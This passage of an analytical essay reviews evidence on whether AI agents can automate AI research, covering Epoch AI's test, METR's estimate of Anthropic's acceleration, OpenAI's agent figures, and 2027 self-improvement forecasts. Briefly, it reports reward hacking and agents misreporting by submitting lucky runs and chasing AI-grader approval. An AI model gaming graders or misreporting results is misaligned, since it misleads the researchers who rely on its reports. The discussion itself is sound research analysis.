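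- They responded to criticism without creativity. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- They didn't go back and start again. One agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and, with more than a hundred hours left, settled on a paper arguing that no such approach could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.
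- They used their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their $3,000 for model use, and one ended its exploration after five hours when it had planned 42.
- They lost track of their instructions. Both papers broke the page limit, and both agents ignored rules on how long to explore.

GPT-5.6 Sol had some of the same failures when the researchers gave it the second question in OpenAI's own agent software. It found more realistic data, but its experiments were also too small and it contributed nothing new. It had the opposite problem with money, spending its whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

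The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. But the agents' own AI reviewers also rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds of revision, so bias probably didn't lead the reviewers to judge good papers as bad. How far the result applies to other research questions is much less certain.

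Conferences have accepted a few papers by AI systems. Sakana submitted three by its AI Scientist-v2 to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. A system called Zochi got a paper into the main programme of a leading language conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* cautions that developers can submit many papers and mention only the accepted ones, and that acceptance depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. These cases therefore don't show how often an agent can write an acceptable paper.

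### Whether clear feedback explains the difference

Across these studies, agents did best where feedback was fast and reliable, and worst where nobody had defined success in numbers. This is to be expected, because an agent can run many more experiments than a person but gains from them only if it can tell which ones worked. AI companies also train their models heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

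But the studies also set different standards for success. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment had to beat a few tuned methods, while those in the shadow evaluation had to satisfy experts applying the standards of a leading conference. The weak-to-strong agents might have failed that test too. None of these studies gave agents the same question with and without a score, which would be the most direct way to distinguish between the two explanations.

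The agents in the shadow evaluation also got feedback, in repeated AI reviews that rated their paper as not good enough, but they couldn't work out how to improve it. Feedback is most useful when small changes produce visible improvements. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks and found that a very simple strategy, keeping any change that raises the score and building on it, did nearly as well as the best complicated one. The simple strategy worked best where opportunities for improvement were common, while agents that explored several directions at once tended to do better where they were rare.

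In most of these tests, people had also designed the measurement in advance. Lyu and colleagues left more of this to the agents. In five tasks on training language models, they let an agent replace two of its three full-sized test runs with a larger number of smaller experiments of its own choosing. Four of the five models did worse with this freedom, although the final score was as clear as before. A clear score may therefore help partly because the agent does not have to decide what to measure. Wen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their success, and expect the main difficulty in this kind of research to shift from having ideas to designing good evaluations.

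InnovationEval is most similar to *MLS-Bench*. InnovationEval's agents had a score to raise, but the strong baseline already included many of the easy gains. The easiest remaining ways to raise the score were copying known methods and rerunning experiments, which is roughly what the agents did.

The same models did much better in the speedrun, which rewards a series of small savings from familiar techniques. Extra computing power probably doesn't explain the difference, because the speedrun's longest runs used eight chips for about eight days, or roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, half of what Epoch AI allowed. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Anthropic limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. That could have held the model back in Epoch AI's test, although it still won the speedrun.

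Reward hacking fits the pattern too. The agents in the shadow evaluation had no score to inflate, and the researchers found no significant reward hacking. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily. A score helps an agent do good work but also gives it something to cheat on. Careful rules can reduce the cheating. Prime Intellect checked its runs hourly and stopped checking after it found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

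### Why the percentages cannot be compared

It would be natural to line up the 97% from the weak-to-strong experiment, the 81.7% from the speedrun, the 29.7% from RSI Bench and the 15% from InnovationEval, and to read them as a scale from easy to hard. But each test puts zero and 100% in a different place:

| Test | What 0% means | What 100% means | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong task, Wen and colleagues | Strong model no better than its weak teacher | Strong model trained on correct answers | 97% |
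| Speedrun, Prime Intellect | A tuned existing method | The human record | 81.7% |
| RSI Bench, Yi and Gosai | A working baseline | The best score possible in theory | 29.7% |
| PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues | No correct answers | Every answer correct | 23.2% |
| InnovationEval, main test | A strong existing method | SDPO | 15% |

The choice of endpoint can change a result completely. In the language-model task from the *Vals RSI Index*, the score is the number of bits needed to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. The starting program scored 1.370 and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 0.823, an improvement of 0.547. The share of the gap that this closes depends on the endpoint:

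| Endpoint | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The published human result, 0.85 | 105% |
| The best score that Vals AI considers possible, 0.60 | 71% |
| Zero, or perfect prediction | 40% |

No model can reach zero loss on this task, because nobody can predict every word of a text. Yi and Gosai give zero loss as one example of a best possible score. If they use it for the pre-training tasks in RSI Bench, some of the 6.2% is due to the scoring scale rather than the agents.

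The result depends just as much on the starting point. The untrained models in *PostTrainBench* averaged 7.5%, so the best agent closed 36% of the gap to the developers' versions. But the same untrained models averaged 18.1% when their prompts included a few worked examples. From that starting point, the best agent closed only 15% of the gap. Sol's share in InnovationEval was also 15%, but the *PostTrainBench* agent used an older model, had a three-hundredth of the computing time, and was trying to match a company's entire post-training instead of one technique.

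The figures also depend on how long the agents work. Fable 5 closed 41% of the speedrun's gap in one day but took more than a week to reach 81.7%. In NanoGPT-Bench, a related test by the company Intology, agents had about 2.7 days and achieved less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months. The shadow evaluation's scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 can't be compared with these percentages, because a reviewer's grade doesn't measure progress from a baseline as a share of human progress.

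## Speeding up research compared with automating it

An agent that can't invent a training technique can still speed up AI research a great deal, because invention takes only part of a researcher's time. Researchers also write code, prepare data, monitor training runs and look for bugs. If agents do most of that work, people have more time for the decisions that agents make badly.

### Amdahl's law

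Amdahl's law gives the size of the gain when only part of a job gets faster. It goes back to the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors help only with the part of a program that they can share:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and s is 100. If p is 0.5, 50 days of work shrink to half a day and the other 50 days don't change, so the project takes 50.5 days, a speed-up of about 2. If p is 0.9, it takes 10.9 days, a speed-up of about 9.

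| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that share is 3 times faster | If it is 100 times faster | If it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 3 | 100 | No limit |

Suppose agents do nine tenths of a company's research 100 times as fast as before, but the last tenth needs the ideas and judgement that Epoch AI's agents lacked. Even if people still had to do all of that tenth, the company would work about nine times as fast as before. If the agents then learned to do it as quickly as the rest, the company would work 100 times as fast. Agents can therefore speed up research a lot today even if they fail a test of discovery, and passing one could be a sign of a much larger speed-up to come.

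OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. In the 90% example, the work that AI can't speed up grows from 10% of the project's time to 92%. Some of that time may be spent waiting, since a training run takes as long when an agent starts it as when a person does.

The formula leaves out the time people spend checking the agents' work. If they need ten days to check the agents' part of the 100-day project, the project takes 20.9 days and the speed-up falls from 9 to about 5. The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. When code takes little effort to produce, they may write programs and run experiments that they would once have skipped, and some of these will be worth little.

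Anthropic's figures on code show how hard it is to estimate the speed-up at a real company. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the figure would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. In all of his models, coding agents alone sped researchers up by a factor of more than two, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

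A strict bottleneck would rule out an eightfold increase in code for many researchers. A reader of Kwa's post pointed out that if each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and the other work used to take half the time, even instant coding could only double the amount of research, and the amount of code with it. For code to grow eightfold, the other work must have taken no more than an eighth of the time. Otherwise, people are now writing more code for each piece of research, which may be useful but means that code has grown more than research.

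### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast a company's models improve, without adding up the separate tasks. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

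Anthropic gave METR access but did not pay for the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes.

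The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

The ratio of the newer trend to the older one was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) puts the newer trend at 29 points a year. A ratio of 1.9 would make the older trend about 15 points a year, so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

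Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would have risen by 20% without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that causes other than AI probably played a part in late 2025.

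None of this means that AI is doing the research alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

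The redactions weaken the 80% estimate most. Outsiders can examine the public AECI graph, but not METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter, but other researchers could have debated it.

METR disclosed some possible conflicts of interest. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

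### Other explanations for the faster progress

Anthropic may simply have benefited later from a change that OpenAI made first. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) points out that progress among the leading models roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. That acceleration came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's own progress sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two.

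If coding agents had caused a separate acceleration on top of the one from reasoning models, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist sees no sign of this. Each company seems to have sped up only once, and nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI capability at about the time reasoning models appeared, which supports the first part of this argument. The second part is less certain because, as nostalgebraist admits, the public data on Anthropic are sparse and noisy. But METR's own finding that other causes mattered in late 2025 fits the argument. A late gain from reasoning models would probably leave Anthropic at a steady new pace, while help from AI should make the pace keep rising as the models improve. One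 year of scores is too little to tell these two patterns apart reliably.

A single large step forward could also look like a faster trend. Claude Mythos belongs to a family of larger models than Anthropic's earlier Opus models, so its high scores may partly reflect a one-time jump. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that this version fits the data quite well, but only if the later trend is also 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. On this reading, progress did accelerate, but by less than METR estimated.

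Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped at Mythos but otherwise continued at the same pace. That argument no longer works once unreleased internal models are included, so the most important data points come from models that outsiders can't test.

The benchmarks are another limitation. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much where correctness is harder to verify. Anthropic's models are also nearing the top scores on many of its benchmarks. So a doubling on AECI does not show that the models are getting better twice as fast at choosing research questions or recognising a promising failure.

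### What a doubling would require of researchers

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

A model's capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the methods that use it. Researchers improve only the methods. Suppose compute and methods each used to add one unit of progress per year. Doubling the total from two units to four, with compute still adding one, would require methods to add three, so they would have to improve three times as fast. If methods contributed two-thirds of the original progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for some uncertainty.

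Better methods in turn need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods = √(research work × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, the rate of progress grows with the square root of research work, so doubling the rate takes four times as much work and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra therefore estimates a four- to ninefold speed-up in research work, and perhaps tenfold today, since later discoveries take more effort than earlier ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up.

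By Amdahl's law, a fourfold speed-up of researchers requires AI to help with at least 75% of their work, and a ninefold speed-up requires at least 89%. In either case, agents could still be poor at inventing techniques. But Cotra's estimate depends heavily on the starting figure for how much AI has sped up overall progress. If that figure were only 1.2, the same calculation, with equal contributions from compute and methods, would give a speed-up in research work of about 2 (1.4 squared).

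Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's result rules out the strongest claims about computing power as a bottleneck, because extra research work has already roughly doubled the pace. Computing power could still become a bottleneck later, when agents produce more ideas than the company has chips to test. Davidson's conclusion depends on AI having caused most of the acceleration, the part of METR's estimate that outsiders are least able to check.

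### OpenAI's figures on its own agents

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, instead estimates how often the company's agents completed individual research tasks that its staff gave them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

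The results depended strongly on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

A made-up example shows what these rates could mean for a researcher. Suppose each task would take a person three hours. Explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour, and when the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task alone:

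| Success rate | Source of the rate | Researcher's average time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | Tasks of two to four hours, March | 2.81 hours | 1.07 |
| 46% | Tasks of two to four hours, October | 2.12 hours | 1.4 |
| 79% | Monitoring training runs | 1.13 hours | 2.7 |
| 25% | Writing inference and serving code | 2.75 hours | 1.09 |

In this example, the March agents were barely worth using, while the October agents saved almost a third of the researcher's time. The benefit would be smaller if checking took longer, and larger if a failed attempt still produced some useful code.

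The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, probably ones they expected an agent to manage, so it is not the share of OpenAI's research that agents do. The rise from 23% would understate the agents' progress if researchers came to trust them with harder tasks, and overstate it if researchers learned to pick more suitable ones.

According to its earlier report, OpenAI arrived at such figures by having an AI system judge the agents' work sessions and excluding those whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving these out could raise or lower the success rate, depending on how many of them were failures. In the six months before that report, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

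Agents also did very little of the high-level planning. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation had 3.1 working days of agent activity for each human working day, but planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, which suggests the agents helped. But the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so some of the increase would probably have happened without them.

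Heavy use of agents doesn't prove their value either. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day on them. A company will pay that much if it expects a large benefit, but the amount spent doesn't measure the research that results. Udinmwen also reports OpenAI's view that people are still central to AI development.

### Sol and Luna

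OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model. Post-training a model does not require a new technique, and an agent can be very useful by applying a company's existing methods well. Sol did badly on a post-training task in Epoch AI's test, but that task was harder because Epoch AI asked it to improve on a strong existing method.

The Luna case is evidence that an agent can do valuable work in producing a model, but not that Sol can discover better ways to train one. To measure Sol's contribution, OpenAI would have to compare Luna with a version that people had post-trained from the same starting point with the same computing power. It would also have to count how often people stepped in to help Sol.

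Having Sol train a smaller model is not recursive self-improvement, since the smaller model is unlikely to be better than Sol at building AI. A company could still save its researchers a lot of time by having a strong model train its smaller ones. Success may depend on the setting, though, because Sol slightly lowered an open model's score on finance questions in Vals AI's test.

### Company data and outside tests

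Companies can observe agents doing the companies' actual research, with the newest models, in-house software and people who know how to use them. Outside tests rarely reproduce these conditions. METR (2026) criticizes most benchmarks of AI research for having no human results for comparison, or only results from people who had 8 or 40 hours, and for often using problems that differ from those in leading laboratories. InnovationEval has a good human result for comparison, but its agents worked on one narrow problem and had no colleagues to ask for help.

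The main weakness of the company data is the lack of a control, so nobody knows how fast Anthropic or OpenAI would have progressed over the same months without AI. METR once had a good way to measure AI's effect on a small scale. In early 2025, it randomly decided whether experienced programmers could use AI on each of their tasks, and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had thought AI was making them about 20% faster.

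METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools but considers the new data unreliable (METR, 2026). Many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who declined are probably the ones AI helps most, so the measured benefit is likely too small. METR also had trouble measuring the time of programmers who ran several agents at once. It believes AI helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it couldn't say by how much.

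Surveys are easier to run but hard to trust. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents typically estimated a threefold increase in their speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. The difference makes sense if AI mainly speeds up less important tasks. METR (2026) also criticised the small sample and question framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report. Anthropic had counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no". The informal estimate by Anthropic's staff of a twelvefold speed-up deserves similar caution.

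Commercial interests can push a company's claims in either direction. Fast progress attracts investors, and Anthropic discussed its acceleration in the document it filed for its planned stock market listing. But Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, so the company has a reason not to announce a doubling too early. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models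 might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can sometimes get partial evidence of whether AI speeds up a company's work without the company's permission. Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced programmer would need to write each change without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor produced what would have taken more than 24 hours of work without AI. This is good evidence that AI speeds up some programming at OpenAI, although it depends on the AI models' estimates and covers only one product.

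The company data are therefore better evidence about acceleration than tests like Epoch AI's, which better measure what agents can do without people. The two are compatible. METR saw a company speeding up while its AI still could not take over the most important parts of model training, and Epoch AI's agents failed at a task of roughly that kind. But Epoch AI tested public models, and companies use stronger ones internally before release, so an outside test may miss an improvement for months.

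## Whether the result counts against imminent self-improving AI

A sceptic could use Epoch AI's result to argue that self-improving AI is still some way off. The argument has three premises:

1. Self-improving AI requires agents that can make discoveries like SDPO without human help.
2. Epoch AI's test shows that the best models can't make such discoveries.
3. That will not change soon.

If all three are true, self-improving AI is not imminent. "Imminent" here means by the end of 2027, because some prominent forecasters now expect AI to surpass the best human researchers by then.

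Owen and Bye defend only part of this argument. They answer their title's question, whether AI can automate AI R&D yet, with "Not yet". But they call progress "exceptionally fast" and say recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### Whether self-improvement needs such discoveries

Agents might improve AI through many small optimisations instead. Twenty changes that each make training 3% more efficient would together make it 81% more efficient, and none has to be a discovery. The company could use the savings to train better agents, which would then look for more changes. Agents already do well at this kind of work, as their results in speeding up training code show.

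AI as Normal Technology expects such work to bring faster progress on narrow goals like efficiency, but not broad self-improvement. One reason, which Salvaggio (2026) gives in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is that training on checkable answers explains much of the recent progress in code and mathematics, and this progress doesn't imply that the models have also improved at the other things self-improvement would require.

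Salvaggio also expects a closed loop to lose variety. The agents in a team are usually copies of one model, so they tend to drift towards the same tasks. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment did this too, but giving each one a different starting direction helped, so the problem may be fairly easy to reduce.

According to Wen, existing systems can keep useful changes from one round to the next and, in limited settings, get better at finding further changes. Researchers have not yet shown that this can continue without restriction or that it reliably speeds up.

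People could also keep supplying the ideas while agents do most of the other work. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark reports that most people at the leading laboratories now code entirely through AI systems. He concludes that AI already automates a major part of AI research and speeds up everyone who works on it. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in this claim but also sees the work up close.

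The AI researchers interviewed two years earlier for Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, expected something like this. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, but most still predicted that AI would speed up the field significantly once it could solve the engineering tests of the time. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* makes the same point and argues that the best way to speed up research for now is to combine people and AI, since each is good at things the other does badly.

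The reply is that the steps people still do become the bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, if people still have to do a tenth of the work, research can speed up at most tenfold. Close to that limit, better agents hardly speed up research, so the gains stop compounding. In Cotra's economic model, a tenfold increase in research work would still make training methods improve about 3.2 times as fast, even with no extra chips for experiments.

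Bottlenecks can also be hard to see in advance. For example, AI as Normal Technology says few people recognised the importance of power supply before companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. It also leaves open whether open-ended research is on the critical path to self-improvement.

The premise is therefore probably right about a loop that runs without people and keeps getting faster, but probably wrong about a large speed-up with people still involved. Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a technique, not whether progress depends on such inventions, so its result is not evidence for or against the premise.

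### Whether the best models really can't make them

Epoch AI's main test covered only one paper, and an agent can fail on one paper through bad luck. An agent able to match one paper in four would fail on a given paper 75% of the time. It would fail on ten papers in a row only about 6% of the time, so ten failures would be far more convincing evidence. A second agent also failed on the same paper, but that adds only a little evidence because SDPO may be unusually hard for both.

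The budget and the setup were fixed too. A reader of AI as Normal Technology's essay commented that an agent's ability to track long-term goals, budget its time and decide when to stop exploring depends partly on the software around the model. The comment was about the shadow evaluation, but it also applies to InnovationEval. A company that built better software around Fable 5 or Sol, or let several agents share their findings, might get better results from the same model.

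Newer models have also overtaken the two in the main test. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-6 Astra scores 166. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it presents in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as its model for the hardest projects.

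Unreleased models are further ahead. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* on LessWrong, notes that Anthropic has mentioned an internal model that scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the index. Fable 5.2, the best public model, scores 179.4. The gap is about three months of progress at Anthropic's recent rate, which dprkay puts at 29 points a year.

The follow-up runs are good evidence against some of these objections. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 also fell short of SDPO, so even a somewhat better model that probably knew the idea was not enough. The runs don't address the objection about relying on one paper, because they used the same paper.

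The two newest models have also done badly on other demanding work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. These tasks differ from inventing a training technique, so the evidence is only indirect, but it shows that a high score on the index doesn't guarantee good work on a real job.

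GPT-6.2 Astra may also repeat the misreporting. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. Astra could therefore have better technical ideas than Sol and still submit its luckiest runs.

To find out whether the newest models can do better, Epoch AI would need a paper that they haven't seen.

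The result is strong evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can't reliably make discoveries like SDPO alone. It is moderate evidence about Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, because the models just before them failed even when they already had the idea. It is weak evidence about unreleased models, especially ones that work in teams and use a company's own software.

### Whether that will change soon

Owen and Bye plan to expand and repeat their test, hoping to see early signs that AI is starting to automate AI research. One round can't show a trend, so evidence about the speed of change has to come from elsewhere.

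On RSI Bench, the agent closed an average of 24.9% of the gap with GPT-6 Astra and 29.7% with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released the two models within months of each other. Reaching 100% would take about fifteen more improvements of that size, but agents could match the best human researchers long before that.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reach a similar conclusion from METR's tests of public models. They add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Outsiders may therefore be slow to notice when agents can do what Epoch AI's agents couldn't.

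Some of the missing skills may take longer to train than others. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that research depends on taste, the sense of which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, and that nobody really knows how to train a model in it. Implementing a known idea seems easier to teach, as the Faraday agent showed. Agents may therefore learn to build SDPO from its paper well before they can invent something like it.

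#### The move to 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects agents to overcome all of these problems within about a year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". It describes this as roughly the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

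In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. By 10 November, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

METR's estimate for Anthropic influenced them more than any other evidence. They take it to mean that AI currently makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of less than 4%. They then forecast the date in several ways:

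| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that each extra point of capability brings | July or December 2027 |
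| Use the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The dates share much of their evidence, so they are not fully separate confirmations of 2027. Most depend on METR's estimate or on figures from inside AI companies, and a mistake in either could shift several of them together. Lifland and colleagues have also not worked out why their model missed the acceleration, and they warn that they published quickly and may have made errors.

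The February date fits poorly with Epoch AI's result. In the median run behind that date, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Epoch AI's agents showed much less taste than that when they ran out of ideas and began repeating the same experiment for lucky scores. But Sol dates from June, and OpenAI may well have had better models internally by September. The result casts much less doubt on 2027 than on the February date.

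Some people expect automation even sooner. Salvaggio reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in November that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months.

#### A more cautious reading

In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, Lambert (2026) interviewed JS Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, before either Epoch AI's test or METR's report came out. Denain didn't think the figures OpenAI and Anthropic had published were strong evidence of imminent, self-sustaining acceleration, or of full automation of the AI researcher's job.

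Denain was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex had been doubling every month. This suggests that they get a lot of value from the tool, but some of them may have switched to it from ChatGPT, whose use isn't included in the figure. The growth also can't last long, because doubling every month means growing about 4,000-fold in a year.

Lambert wondered whether people at the companies had become more alarmed because of evidence that outsiders hadn't seen, or because the culture inside the companies had changed. Denain guessed that insiders had seen nothing specific that would justify far more alarm, but thought the public evidence was already enough to justify taking the feedback between AI and AI research seriously and tracking it.

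METR's report, which came six weeks later, counts somewhat against Denain's guess about insiders, because Anthropic removed most of METR's most informative evidence from the report. But much of that evidence was ambiguous, so it may not have been alarming.

By November, the debate was mostly about METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues responded to it, as did Davidson. Salvaggio, a sceptic, criticised it and relied on the shadow evaluation for evidence that agents are poor researchers. Epoch AI's test could have supported the sceptics, but it would not have changed a forecast for the end of 2027 much.

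#### How far one failure should move a forecast

A failed test is strong evidence against a forecast only if the agents would probably have passed had the forecast been right. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2027. Even if that is going to happen, agents from mid-2026 would probably have failed, because AI still had more than a year to improve. Say the chance of failure was 80% in that case, and 97% if automation takes longer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives:

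new probability = (0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.97) = 0.26

The reader's estimate should fall from 30% to 26%. Under the same assumptions, it would have risen to 74% if an agent had matched SDPO. The failure changes the estimate less because most people should have expected it, whatever they thought about 2027.

The result is stronger evidence against forecasts that full automation is only a few months away. Suppose a reader gave a 10% chance to full automation within six months of the test, and thought that agents that close to full automation would fail the test only 40% of the time. The reader should then lower the 10% to about 4%. All these probabilities are made up. A reader who thinks that progress usually comes slowly, with many visible steps before full automation, should lower both forecasts further.

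Epoch AI's result therefore gives very little support to the premise that nothing will change soon. The rapid progress on other tests is evidence against that premise, although none of those tests shows how quickly agents are acquiring research taste.

### Whether automation would set off an explosion

AI could take over all AI research in 2027 without causing an intelligence explosion. Davidson treats these as two questions. After METR's report, Davidson made a large change on the first, and now expects full automation much sooner. The change on the second was only moderate. An explosion requires AI progress to keep accelerating after automation, even without more computing power, and that depends on a chain of three steps:

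- More capable AI does more research work.
- More research work adds up to more research effort overall, unless a shortage of chips for experiments holds it back.
- More research effort produces more capable AI.

Davidson now thinks the link from capability to research work is much stronger than it had seemed, because a moderate rise in capability recently brought a large rise in work. The link from work to overall effort is less certain. Some training methods may show their value only in very large training runs, so a company with a fixed number of chips might never find them. The link from effort back to capability looks only a little stronger, partly because reinforcement learning had made progress easier for a while. Davidson concludes that an explosion still may or may not happen, and is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project is.

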